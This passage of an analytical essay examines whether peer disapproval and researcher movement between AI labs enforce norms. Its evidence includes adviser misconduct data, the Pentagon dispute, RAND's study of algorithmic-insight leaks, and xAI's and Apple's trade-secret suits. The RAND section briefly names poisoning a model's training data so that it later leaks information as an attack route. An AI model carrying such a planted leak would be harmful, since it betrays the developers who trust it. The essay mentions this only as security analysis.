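| | Advisers with misconduct that year | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Left their firm by the next year | 48% | 19% |
| Found another job in the industry within a year, among those who left | 44% | 52% |
| Left the industry | 27% | 9% |

Individual firms are fairly strict about misconduct, and stricter when the offence is more serious. The more a firm had to pay the customer, the more likely the adviser was to leave. But other firms in the industry then hire many of these advisers. Misconduct is associated with a 29-percentage-point rise in the chance of leaving the firm but only an 18-point rise in the chance of leaving the industry, so by this rough measure other employers undo more than a third of the discipline. About a third of advisers with a misconduct record are repeat offenders.

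Rehired advisers do end up in worse jobs, at firms that pay about 10 per cent less and that fewer people want to work for. These firms employ more people with misconduct records and are less likely to fire anyone for new misconduct. Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct*, call this "matching on misconduct". They argue that it survives because many customers don't know the register exists or can't interpret it, so a firm can keep offenders without losing its business. Farrell, in *This is how unethical financial advisers can get away with it*, describes the result as two very different job markets.

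Most people choose when to change jobs, so those who move after misconduct may differ from others who move. Egan and colleagues therefore looked at firms that had closed, where everyone had to find new work whatever their record, and found similar results.

The punishment is also uneven. Matvos and Seru report that women were 9 percentage points more likely than men to lose their jobs after misconduct, although women's offences cost their firms less on average. The gap was 32 points at firms with no female executives and disappeared at firms with equal numbers of male and female executives. Men with names common among ethnic minorities faced a similar gap, which shrank when managers came from their own group. Managers seem to be more forgiving of people like themselves. Early colleagues from Google Brain and OpenAI now run several of the labs, and if they are as lenient towards old friends,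 the best-connected researchers will have the least to fear from disapproval.

These findings complicate the theory of reputations that follow people from job to job, because even a reliable record is of limited use when some employers don't mind what is in it. Advisers' records are public and follow them almost perfectly, yet close to half of those who leave after misconduct are working in the industry again within a year.

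Unlike finance, AI has no register and no procedure for deciding whether a complaint about a researcher is justified, so a lab that ignores a rumour may simply doubt it. The two fields also differ in who is harmed. A financial adviser who cheats customers may well cheat the next firm's customers and expose that firm to claims. A researcher who takes a former employer's secrets has harmed a competitor of the new employer, and the new employer may even benefit. Labs may therefore be more tempted than financial firms to tolerate misconduct, at least of this kind.

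However, a handful of frontier labs could exclude an offender far more easily than thousands of advisory firms could. Suppose each employer would independently refuse an offender 80 per cent of the time. All of them would refuse only about 1 per cent of the time if there were 20 employers, but about a third of the time if there were five. But labs are less willing to refuse someone with scarce skills. If each of the five would refuse only half the time, the offender would be shut out in 3 per cent of cases. Advisers with records also tend to move to worse firms, which a sought-after AI researcher may not need to do.

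### What a lab can lose

A lab that loses people's respect may have trouble recruiting. Dario Amodei asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down, to try to make that loss visible. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) quotes him as saying that a company "gets really sick of it" after hearing this five times.

Anthropic gains from being thought responsible, so Amodei is not a neutral source. The recruits' explanations may also be incomplete. Anthropic's shares had risen by more than a quarter between its November flotation and early December, and a candidate who accepts its offer may like both the safety practices and the shares. Principles are also a more pleasant reason to give a disappointed recruiter than higher pay. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that every Anthropic candidate has a culture interview, which includes a question about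 putting the company's mission ahead of its future share price, so new recruits have had some practice at giving the principled answer. A source also told Axios that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

Disapproval may have made it harder for OpenAI to compete for researchers in 2024. Helen Toner, a former board member, said that Sam Altman had given the board no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch and had misled it about the company's safety standards. Lazzaro (2024) thought the resulting distrust might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. More engineers have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, which is consistent with this view, but better pay and faster growth could also explain it. OpenAI still hired far more people in 2025 than it lost.

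Researchers sometimes refuse to discuss a job. Fortune (2025) reported Amodei as saying that some Anthropic staff who had received large offers from Meta "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". This resembles the refusal to deal that the theory recommends, but Amodei did not say that they were punishing Meta, and they may have been happy at Anthropic.

A rich lab can also offset disapproval by paying its researchers more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab employs 3,000 researchers at an average of $1 million a year, and that a scandal forces it to pay 10 per cent more to keep and replace them. The scandal would cost the lab $300 million a year, which would deter a careless breach with little to gain from it but might not deter an early release that the lab expects to bring in billions.

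### The Pentagon dispute

In February and March 2026, staff at rival labs publicly took sides over a norm. Anthropic was renegotiating its Pentagon contract and wanted to rule out the use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the administration cancelled its government contracts and labelled it a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously applied only to foreign firms. Within hours of the breakdown, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, seemingly on terms that Anthropic had rejected. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) gives this account.

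Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. Then, hours after Anthropic sued over the designation, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed an amicus brief, which gives a court the views of people who are not parties to the case. The signers, who included Google's then chief scientist, Jeff Dean, acted in a personal capacity and argued that the blacklisting would make the whole American AI industry less competitive.

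The speed suggests that people at the two companies were already in touch and had prepared. It also suggests that loyalty to an employer doesn't stop researchers from backing a competitor they think is right, even one whose chief executive is publicly attacking their own.

The brief is weak evidence of punishment, though. It supported Anthropic, which had kept to its limits, against the government, and the signers asked the court for nothing against OpenAI. They also had their own reasons to object, because an administration that could blacklist Anthropic could do the same to their employers. The letter comes closer to a sanction, since it pressed the companies that might accept the Pentagon's terms. But its signers were pressing their own bosses, which employees can do without ties to other labs.

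The only known resignation is that of Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI since November 2024 and left over the Pentagon deal. She said surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Nolan wrote that OpenAI had lost "at least one" employee this way, and others may have left quietly. Hundreds of people signed the letter, far more than are known to have resigned, but signing was a much smaller sacrifice.

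The public also rewarded Anthropic. Axios reports that its Claude app reached first place on the US app store charts after the dispute. But these were customers, who could learn about the widely reported dispute without knowing anyone at the labs.

However, Anthropic kept to its limits and lost its government contracts, while the company that stepped in gained one. Similarly, in 2018, Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse aerial surveillance images for the US military. Their objections contributed to Google's decision not to renew the work, and Amazon and Microsoft took it over. Staff pressure changed what Google did, but the military still got much the same service. A norm against a kind of work needs support at every company able to do it, and peers would have to make accepting the contract do a company more harm than good.

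### When the critic is a competitor

The heads of the labs often criticise one another, and there is good reason to discount what they say. During the Pentagon dispute, Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies". Altman answered indirectly that it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Both men were competing for the same staff, customers and public sympathy, and anyone who knew they disliked each other could have predicted most of this exchange without knowing anything about the contract.

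An accusation is stronger evidence when the critic would be unlikely to make it if it were false. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a lab has broken a promise. A rival chief executive would accuse it 60 per cent of the time if it had, and 40 per cent of the time if it had not, so hearing the accusation should raise your estimate only to about 14 per cent. A former colleague with no stake might speak up 30 per cent of the time if the accusation were true and 2 per cent if it were false. Hearing it from them should raise your estimate to about 63 per cent, even though they usually keep quiet.

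By this reasoning, the most persuasive critics are people who lose something by speaking. The OpenAI staff who backed Anthropic in court were helping a competitor, and Kalinowski gave up a senior job. Toner did not run a rival lab, but she had been on the board that briefly removed Altman in 2023 and had reason to defend that decision. Murati testified in the 2026 trial involving OpenAI that she could not trust everything Altman said, according to a report carried by techyes. She risked more by lying as a witness than a chief executive does by lying in a post online, but by then she had founded a competing company and lost several colleagues to OpenAI.

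In the Zoph affair, at least one onlooker discounted an accusation because of who made it. Siegler read the charge as a version of "you can't quit, you're fired", made to hurt someone who was leaving. He called this speculation, and it may be unfair to Murati. But any lab that accuses a departing employee will meet the same suspicion, even if the accusation is true. The former employer usually knows the most about a person's conduct, but because staff move between rivals so frequently, it is often also a competitor with a grievance.

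Amodei and Altman are rivals with high standing in the field, but when both criticised Meta's enormous pay offers in 2025 as destructive of company culture, their criticism seems to have had little effect. Meta was still hiring prominent researchers from competitors in August 2026, when Metz joined. Meanwhile, the former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman said that OpenAI was offering people at Thinking Machines "insane packages" to return. Each lab finds large offers useful when it is the one hiring, and no one has visibly suffered for continuing to make them.

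### Has any lab changed course?

A clear case of peer disapproval changing a lab's behavior would meet four conditions. The lab was doing something or had announced that it would. People at other labs objected, and the lab's leaders knew. The lab then stopped or dropped the plan, and gave up something of value by doing so. Pressure from the law, customers, the press or the lab's own employees would not explain the change equally well. This last condition is the hardest to establish because a scandal tends to produce all of these pressures at about the same time.

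Four episodes come closest.

| Episode | What changed | Who applied pressure | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Google did not renew the work | Google's employees | The known pressure came from inside the company |
| OpenAI's exit terms, 2024 | OpenAI gave up its power to cancel vested shares | Reporters and former staff | It moved after the press had published the terms |
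| Greg Brockman's political donation, 2026 | He dropped plans to give another $25 million | Researchers who criticised the group | A wider political backlash came at the same time |
| Candidates who chose Anthropic | Rivals reviewed their safety policies, according to Amodei | People who had turned the rivals down | The claim comes from a competitor and lacks detail |

The last of these involves the right mechanism, because the pressure comes from people the companies wanted to hire. CFi.CN's *Anthropic CEO用拒信战术 倒逼AI同行重视安全* (2026), a Chinese summary of Amodei's remarks, says that several rivals began examining their policies after repeated feedback of this kind and gradually strengthened their safety measures. It does not name the rivals or the measures. A lab might also have been planning the same change for other reasons, such as a new state law or an incident of its own.

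None of the four is a clear case. OpenAI's Pentagon contract would be a poor fifth example. Even if the company softened its terms, its own staff and the public were objecting at the same time as people elsewhere in the field, so it would be hard to tell whose objections led to the change.

The lack of a clear case is weaker evidence against peer pressure than it may seem. Executives who give in to criticism from rivals have little reason to admit it. A manager may also drop an idea after imagining what former colleagues would think of it, and nobody would report that. But unreported cases can't count as evidence for peer pressure either, and there are several known occasions on which a lab heard the disapproval and went ahead.

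The labs' recruiting records could help settle the question, because recruiters commonly ask candidates why they declined an offer. If companies that repeatedly heard about the same safety practice from candidates adopted it sooner than other companies, and before any law required it, that would support Amodei's claim. Anthropic could start by publishing which practices its recruits mentioned, to which companies, and when. Those companies could then say what they changed and why.

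## How much technical knowledge spreads when researchers move and talk?

A lab that hires a researcher despite an accusation usually wants what the researcher knows. It is hard to measure how much of that knowledge passes between companies, because rival labs would end up with similar methods even if nobody changed jobs. They read the same papers, sometimes have the same ideas, and study one another's products.

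### Why techniques leak more easily than models

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. Insights leak more easily than a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, mostly because they are much smaller. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, while a 200-word explanation of a training trick takes up about 1,200 bytes, nearly a billion times less. Someone can hear the trick over dinner and remember it, but stealing the weights requires copying a huge file out of a guarded system.

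The fullest study of how algorithmic insights leak is RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues argue that the risk depends on how complex an insight is, how many staff need it for their work, where the company keeps it, and how much outsiders can infer from the finished product. They found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. For example, the transformer's attention mechanism is one of the field's most valuable ideas, but it is compact enough that something like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

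Other know-how is too extensive to pass on in conversation. A lab's training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and the people who built it remember which parts are fragile and which promising ideas failed. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so a rival that wants it has to hire someone who has it.

A lab can save time by learning what failed elsewhere, even if it never learns what worked. Suppose ten designs look equally promising, only one works, and each takes a month to test. A lab that tests them one by one needs five and a half months on average to find the one that works. A new hire who remembers that seven of the ten failed elsewhere cuts the average to two months, without bringing any files.

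A leak is also more useful to some recipients than to others. Anyone with suitable computers can run stolen weights immediately. An insight can improve several generations of models, but only if the recipient has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Rival frontier labs have all three, so they can make the most use of what the researchers they hire from one another know.

### What security experts worry about

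RAND's study draws on 20 experts, who took part in a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 either in person or by sending in their answers. They rated how feasible various routes of attack would be for five classes of attacker. The weakest class was a lone amateur with several days and $1,000, and the strongest was a state operation with 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion.

The resulting list has 44 routes. Most also apply to model weights, but six are new. Two are former employees and elicitation (steering someone in an innocent-looking conversation towards revealing something they shouldn't). Three involve watching or listening to people at work, from outside the building, from inside it, or over someone's shoulder. The last is poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks information.

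The participants worried most about leaks through people, including researchers bribed or seduced by spies and employees who say too much at conferences and social events. They thought even a lone amateur could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that people who leave may not realise that something they know is secret, and that AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly.

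These ratings describe what could happen, not how many leaks have occurred. RAND's breakdown of the 20 participants includes one expert in AI research and three in human-intelligence attacks, and specialists in spying may give spying high ratings. The category of former employees is also broad, covering both someone who sells documents to a foreign government and someone who does good work for a competitor. RAND's example is a US indictment of a Chinese national accused of uploading a technology company's proprietary information before leaving to start a business, which is far from what most people do when they change labs.

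### The San Francisco party argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that AI labs were losing many secrets through talk and job moves. In 2024, the year OpenAI fired him, he argued that thousands of people at the labs could see the most important secrets, with hardly any vetting or internal barriers. In his view, foreign agents could learn secrets by going to a San Francisco party or looking through an office window, without an elaborate operation, and a Chinese lab could offer anyone with access $100 million to switch sides. He predicted that without much better security, key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months. He thought that well-kept secrets could be worth as much as ten to a hundred times more computing power.

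The 24 months ended in mid-2026, and part of the prediction has held up, since followers did catch up quickly. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and several labs had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that some used several times less computing power. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its R1 model with perhaps a tenth of the computing power used for o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

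Other developments fit the argument less well. Aschenbrenner expected Chinese labs to get stuck without American breakthroughs, but DeepSeek developed notable efficiency techniques itself. Few researchers seem to have moved to Chinese labs. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of the Chinese lab Zhipu AI, has also said that the gap with the United States might be widening, which would be surprising if everything important had leaked.

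We would expect labs to catch up quickly if valuable secrets leaked, but also if labs had few secrets that could hold a competitor back for long, so the speed alone doesn't show which is true. Shlegeris's view is closer to the second explanation.

The timing of o1 is weak evidence that gossip did not spread the method efficiently, since at least one well-staffed lab should otherwise have got there sooner. OpenAI kept the model secret for about ten months, and no rival released anything comparable in that time, even though rumours of the work had reached the press. Competitors followed once OpenAI had shown publicly that the approach worked. But Epoch AI also repeats a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after the announcement. At that speed, Anthropic had probably been working on something similar beforehand, perhaps from its own ideas, perhaps with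 help from former OpenAI staff.

### Other ways to catch up

A lab can catch up with a leading one in at least five ways, only one of which depends on ties between staff. Each way leaves somewhat different evidence.

| Cause | What crosses between labs | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The main idea, often with details | Teams with no contacts at the leading lab catch up too |
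| Independent discovery | Nothing | Labs reach similar results by different designs, or before anyone has announced one |
| Distillation | A model's behaviour, without the method behind it | The new model writes like the old one and does worse outside the tasks it copied |
| More computing power | Nothing | Results improve in line with spending |
| Moves and talk | Details, failed attempts and tacit knowledge | An unpublished method appears soon after a particular hire |

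The best example of what people can do with public information is RoseTTAFold, a biology system that a small team of academics built within seven months of DeepMind's release of a similar system, AlphaFold 2. The team knew the outline of DeepMind's design, but DeepMind did not publish the exact architecture or training method until the day the team's own paper came out. On one standard measure RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2, and by Epoch AI's estimates RoseTTAFold needed about half the computing power. A rough public description was enough for the team to match most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and a former DeepMind engineer might have helped them close the remaining ten-point gap.

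Much of what a lab gains from a competitor's work can come from knowing that something is possible, which it can learn without any employee talking. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because a lab that has seen a competitor succeed will put far more effort into an approach it might otherwise have abandoned.

Distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, doesn't require contact between staff either. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might come to 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). One project needed only about 4 billion tokens to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models, though smaller student models retain less of this ability. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per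 cent, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation lets a lab shrink a tenfold shortage of computing power severalfold, but not eliminate it. It considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how poorer labs keep up.

Epoch AI is more sceptical about how much labs gain by copying techniques. Companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on training their final models, which they would be unlikely to do if they could learn what works from leaks. A copied method also takes time to use, because the follower has to train a new model while the leader moves on. And knowledge passes both ways between rich labs and poorer ones such as Mistral, because researchers move in both directions and the rich labs can read whatever the poorer ones publish.

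The last of these points matters less between frontier labs. Suppose a lab's strength is its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. A lab with ten times the computing power of a rival and methods three times as efficient is 30 times ahead. If all its techniques leak, it is still ten times ahead, but if the two labs had equal computing power, the same leak would eliminate its lead. Epoch AI was asking whether poor labs could catch rich ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all rich, so techniques probably account for more of the difference between them, and a well-informed recruit could matter more.

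It is unknown how much more technical knowledge spreads because researchers move and talk. Epoch AI discusses gossip, job moves and reconstruction from public information together, and does not estimate a separate effect for any of them. A better estimate would need records of when each lab first tried each major technique. Researchers could then check whether labs tended to try a technique after hiring from the lab that had it first, and whether labs without such hires were slower. Labs have little reason to share such records, since some entries might be used as evidence in court.

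### What engineers carried between earlier companies

Other industries have better records of how knowledge spreads. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999), by Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut, used patents to trace ideas in the semiconductor industry. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations roughly show where an idea went. The paper tested whether patents that cited influential chip patents came from the same region as those chip patents more often than similar patents that did not cite them. In some regions they did, most clearly in Silicon Valley, which suggests that the knowledge was staying local.

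Almeida and Kogut then traced the inventors' careers through the employers named on their successive patents. More knowledge spread locally where engineers moved more often between local firms. This is the most direct evidence that engineers carry technical knowledge from job to job, but patent examiners add some citations themselves. Regions where engineers change jobs often also tend to have many shared suppliers, conferences and friendships, any of which could spread the same ideas. Patents also record only what companies chose to make public. Frontier labs keep many of their most valuable training methods unpatented, so a similar study of them would miss much of the knowledge that matters.

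Silicon Valley deserves its reputation for job-hopping. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer used a monthly US government survey to study college-educated men in the computer industry. On average, about 2.4 per cent of them changed employer each month, and living in Silicon Valley added roughly 0.8 of a percentage point. At 3.2 per cent a month, about one in three would move within a year. By the rough calculation from Zeki's data, about 21 per cent of OpenAI's researchers and 7 per cent of Anthropic's leave in a year. These labs may therefore be losing people no faster than ordinary computer firms in the same area did a generation ago.

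Fallick and colleagues also found that computer workers elsewhere in California changed jobs about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests that state law plays a part. But Californians in other industries changed jobs no more often than people in other states, so the law seems to permit job-hopping without being enough to cause it. Fallick and colleagues argue that the computer industry benefits from this mobility because workers move quickly to whichever firm has the best design. However, firms also have less reason to invest in knowledge that employees will soon take elsewhere.

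Engineers also share know-how without changing jobs. For *Cooperation between Rivals* (1987), Eric von Hippel interviewed managers and engineers at American steel minimills, small plants that make steel from scrap. At nearly all of them, staff regularly swapped know-how with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would phone somebody at another mill, who would answer if the information seemed unlikely to help a competitor much. The caller was then expected to return the favour, and people who didn't soon stopped getting help.

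A prisoner's dilemma can model how firms trade know-how. Each firm has a piece of know-how worth R to any firm that uses it, plus an extra E to its owner if no other firm has it. Two firms that swap get 2R each. If they don't swap, each gets R + E, so swapping is better for both only when R is larger than E. A firm that takes the other's know-how and gives nothing back gets the most, 2R + E. If the firms deal with each other repeatedly and a cheated firm never helps the cheat again, they can sustain honest swapping as long as their patience, measured by the discount factor δ, is at least E / R.

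Suppose two rival firms each have a piece of know-how the other lacks. Each piece is worth 3 to a firm that has it, plus an extra 1 if the other firm doesn't. If the firms deal with each other repeatedly, they can sustain trading as long as each values the next round's payoff at least one-third as much as the current one's. If the extra value of exclusivity rises to 5, both firms do better by not trading, however patient they are. Engineers at rival labs might therefore share ways to stop a training run from crashing, but say nothing about the design of an unreleased model.

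Like Ellickson's whalers, Von Hippel's engineers enforced a norm informally, and they did so across company lines. The norm protected their own exchange of favours, and nobody cut a mill off for endangering the public. The study shows that people at competing firms can punish one another for being ungenerous, but not that they would punish a competitor for being reckless.

### What the law lets people take with them

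California law makes almost all non-compete clauses void, so a researcher in San Francisco can leave one lab and start at its main competitor days later. English courts enforce non-compete clauses that go no further than the employer's legitimate interests require, which is how DeepMind could reportedly keep some departing employees from joining rivals for six to twelve months.

Technical knowledge loses value while a researcher is away from work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace still holds, the methods a researcher remembers after six months away need roughly 1.7 times as much computing power as current ones to reach the same performance, and after twelve months roughly 2.8 times. An unusually good idea could keep its value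 much longer.

Where non-compete clauses are void, employers depend mainly on confidentiality agreements and trade secret law. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company must show that it had a trade secret and that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used it. Discovering the same thing independently is legal, and so is reverse engineering a lawfully bought product. A court may not stop people from taking a job merely because of what they know. Researchers can therefore take their general skill anywhere but must leave their employer's files behind. The details they remember of a confidential method are protected in principle, but a former employer will struggle to prove that a researcher used them.

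The first major case between two frontier labs failed because misconduct was hard to prove. In August 2025 xAI sued its former researcher Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted taking secrets about its Grok models to bring to OpenAI. A month later it filed a separate suit against OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the second suit in February 2026. In her view, xAI had not identified any misconduct by OpenAI and had only pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time.

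xAI tried and failed to get six more months to strengthen its claims, then filed an amended complaint in March. The new version relied on how OpenAI had recruited Li, including questions about his past projects and discussions of where he would fit best. On 15 June Lin dismissed the suit again and did not let xAI amend it further. She called these steps a routine part of hiring and wrote that if they counted as encouraging theft, employers could be liable whenever they asked candidates about their past work. To get further, xAI needed facts suggesting that OpenAI had itself encouraged or taken part in the theft.

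None of this establishes what Li or the other seven took with them. Lin did not weigh evidence about what happened, because at this stage a judge decides only whether the complaint, if true, would amount to a breach of the law. Her ruling leaves a good deal to informal norms. Interviewers may lawfully ask what a candidate worked on, and a nervous or ambitious candidate may reveal too much, as some reportedly do in China. If labs think it wrong to use interviews to learn a competitor's methods, they will mostly have to enforce that norm themselves.

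### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple's trade secrets suit against OpenAI has got further than xAI's did. Apple filed it on 10 July 2026 against OpenAI, its subsidiary io Products, and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. The disputed secrets concern consumer devices, so the case provides little evidence about how AI techniques spread, but it challenges the same kind of hiring. Apple alleges more active conduct than xAI did. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), Apple alleges that Tan and Liu used its confidential information to get more information from Apple staff in job interviews, and coached new recruits on how to avoid scrutiny as they left.

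No court has yet decided whether any of this is true.

| Allegation | Reply | Position in court |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff used Apple's secrets to develop hardware | OpenAI, Tan and Liu deny it | Undecided |
| At least 11 more former Apple employees kept or used its information | OpenAI denies wrongdoing | Undecided |
| Liu used a file containing Apple trade secrets in March 2026 | The defendants' expert found no sign that he used such a file with any AI platform | The judge declined to weigh the experts' competing findings in October |
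| A worker who went back to Apple took OpenAI's secrets along | Apple denies using him to get them | Undecided |

Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports the second allegation and quotes Apple as calling the problem "misappropriation at the organizational level". This allegation would bring the number of people accused, including Tan and Liu, to at least 13. OpenAI says that 400 people have moved to it from Apple, so the accusations, even if all true, involve only about 3 per cent of them. Apple's lawyer made a similar point in court, saying that OpenAI had a few bad apples, not 400.

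Judge Edward Davila has so far ruled only on what the two sides must do before trial. On 13 October he ordered the defendants to hand over some records quickly, including the guides and scripts OpenAI uses to interview candidates from Apple for its hardware group. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that he found Apple's concern about preserving evidence "well-taken". But he refused a request for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, and he saw some merit in the defendants' complaint that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files.

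The next day Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction barring former employees now at OpenAI from using its secrets, as Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reports. He balked at Apple's proposal to inspect every device and repository that held its secrets, and was considering OpenAI's request to dismiss the whole case. An injunction before trial reflects a judge's view of who is likely to win and what harm might happen in the meantime, rather than a finding that anyone stole anything.

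Mendes (2026), in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, writes that OpenAI voluntarily agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues. In late October the court ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruiting and its employees' devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

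OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026), OpenAI claims that Apple obtained confidential plans by rehiring an employee who had spent six months at OpenAI. OpenAI had earlier told the court that this person sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts. It now also accuses Apple of setting a trap for people who leave, by encouraging staff to work on personal devices and accounts and then making it hard to separate work material from personal material. Apple calls the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its own case.

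Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) gives the trial date as 19 July 2027. It also quotes an Apple spokesperson saying the court has already ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information. It is unclear whether that order is the injunction Davila was considering or one recording OpenAI's voluntary promise.

Lawsuits give a skewed picture of how knowledge spreads. Investigators can trace a copied file but not an employee's memory of how a colleague solved a problem, so companies sue mostly over documents, even if more knowledge moves between them in employees' memories. If OpenAI's interview guides become public at trial, they may reveal more than the files, because they will show whether the company set out to learn a rival's secrets from job applicants or, as OpenAI maintains, held ordinary interviews.

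### What faster spread does to safety

When techniques spread faster, a leading lab has less time to be careful before it loses its lead. At the historical pace of improvement, a lab that keeps eight months of progress secret has methods twice as efficient as its nearest competitor's. If the competitor is only two months behind, the advantage shrinks to about 1.2 times. A lab that is six months ahead can also spend four months on extra testing and still release first, which would be impossible with a two-month lead.

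A long lead gives a lab time to be cautious, but the lab may prefer to spend that time getting further ahead. Leaks that shorten this lead could even reduce the pressure to race. Fallick and colleagues' argument about investment applies here, since a lab that expects to lose any advantage within weeks gains less by cutting corners to get it. Which effect is stronger depends on what the labs are competing for. If being first brings customers who rarely switch, even a lead of a few weeks is worth a risk.

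Safety techniques spread through the same channels as other technical knowledge. One of the most important is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described an early version in 2017, and two of them, Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, later took their experience to Anthropic. The method helps to make models better behaved, but also much more useful and so easier to sell. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that anyone who had obtained it before publication could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards. A lab could not have shared the safety benefits of such a technique without sharing the commercial benefits too.

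The spread of technical knowledge also makes it harder for one lab to dominate. If only one company understood its methods, outsiders would have to trust its claims that its models were safe. Researchers at a competitor with similar methods can more easily spot an implausible claim, because they know what the tests involve and where such systems tend to go wrong. Labs need this expertise to hold one another to norms.

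Each additional lab that can build a dangerous model is one more that has to follow safety norms. If each capable lab independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping to a norm, the chance that all of them do is 73 per cent with three labs and 43 per cent with eight. Techniques applied after a model's main training are a particular concern, because a small team can often afford to use them on a model that anyone can download.

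## Does changing labs spread norms or weaken them?

Researchers who change labs take their knowledge and their ideas about acceptable conduct with them. Someone who leaves over a rushed safety test may persuade the next employer to test more carefully, but the old employer has one fewer person who objects.

### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, by the economist Albert Hirschman (1970), describes two ways people respond when a firm, organisation or country they belong to gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and try to change things (voice). Exit can weaken voice because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which kept giving poor service after lorries began to compete with it. The customers most likely to complain switched to lorries, and the railway could survive on public money without them. A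 well-funded lab is in much the same position if it can easily replace researchers who leave over safety with others who don't share their concerns.

Being able to leave can also give employees more influence, since managers pay more attention to people who might quit. OpenAI's staff showed this in November 2023, after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Fletcher and Khan note that even Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, signed it. The staff had used their mobility against the board, whose job was to hold the company's leaders to account. Nobody has publicly organised a threat on that scale over a safety demand.

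A threat to leave works only if the lab's decision affects whether the person goes. Suppose n researchers object to a plan and each would cost L to replace. Each leaves with probability q₁ if the lab goes ahead and q₀ if it gives way. By giving way, the lab saves an expected

n · L · (q₁ − q₀)

Suppose 50 researchers object to a lab's plan, and each would cost $10 million to replace. Half would leave if the lab went ahead, and 10 per cent would leave anyway, so the lab saves $200 million by listening to them. If better offers from rivals raise those figures to 60 and 40 per cent, more researchers leave, but the lab saves only $100 million by listening. Mobility gives researchers less power over a lab's conduct when they mostly leave for better jobs.

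### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 drew attention to his criticisms, but the company lost one of the most senior people arguing for caution internally. Within days, OpenAI broke up the team he had co-led, and he joined Anthropic later that month.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and a main developer of reinforcement learning from human feedback, followed Leike to Anthropic in August. His move looks less like a protest than Leike's, since he wrote in his public farewell that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and hands-on research, and that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment work. About six months later he left Anthropic and became chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

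Neither man had much to teach Anthropic about safety norms, since its founders had left OpenAI over safety more than three years earlier. They brought expertise, but their moves probably affected attitudes at Anthropic less than the balance of opinion at OpenAI.

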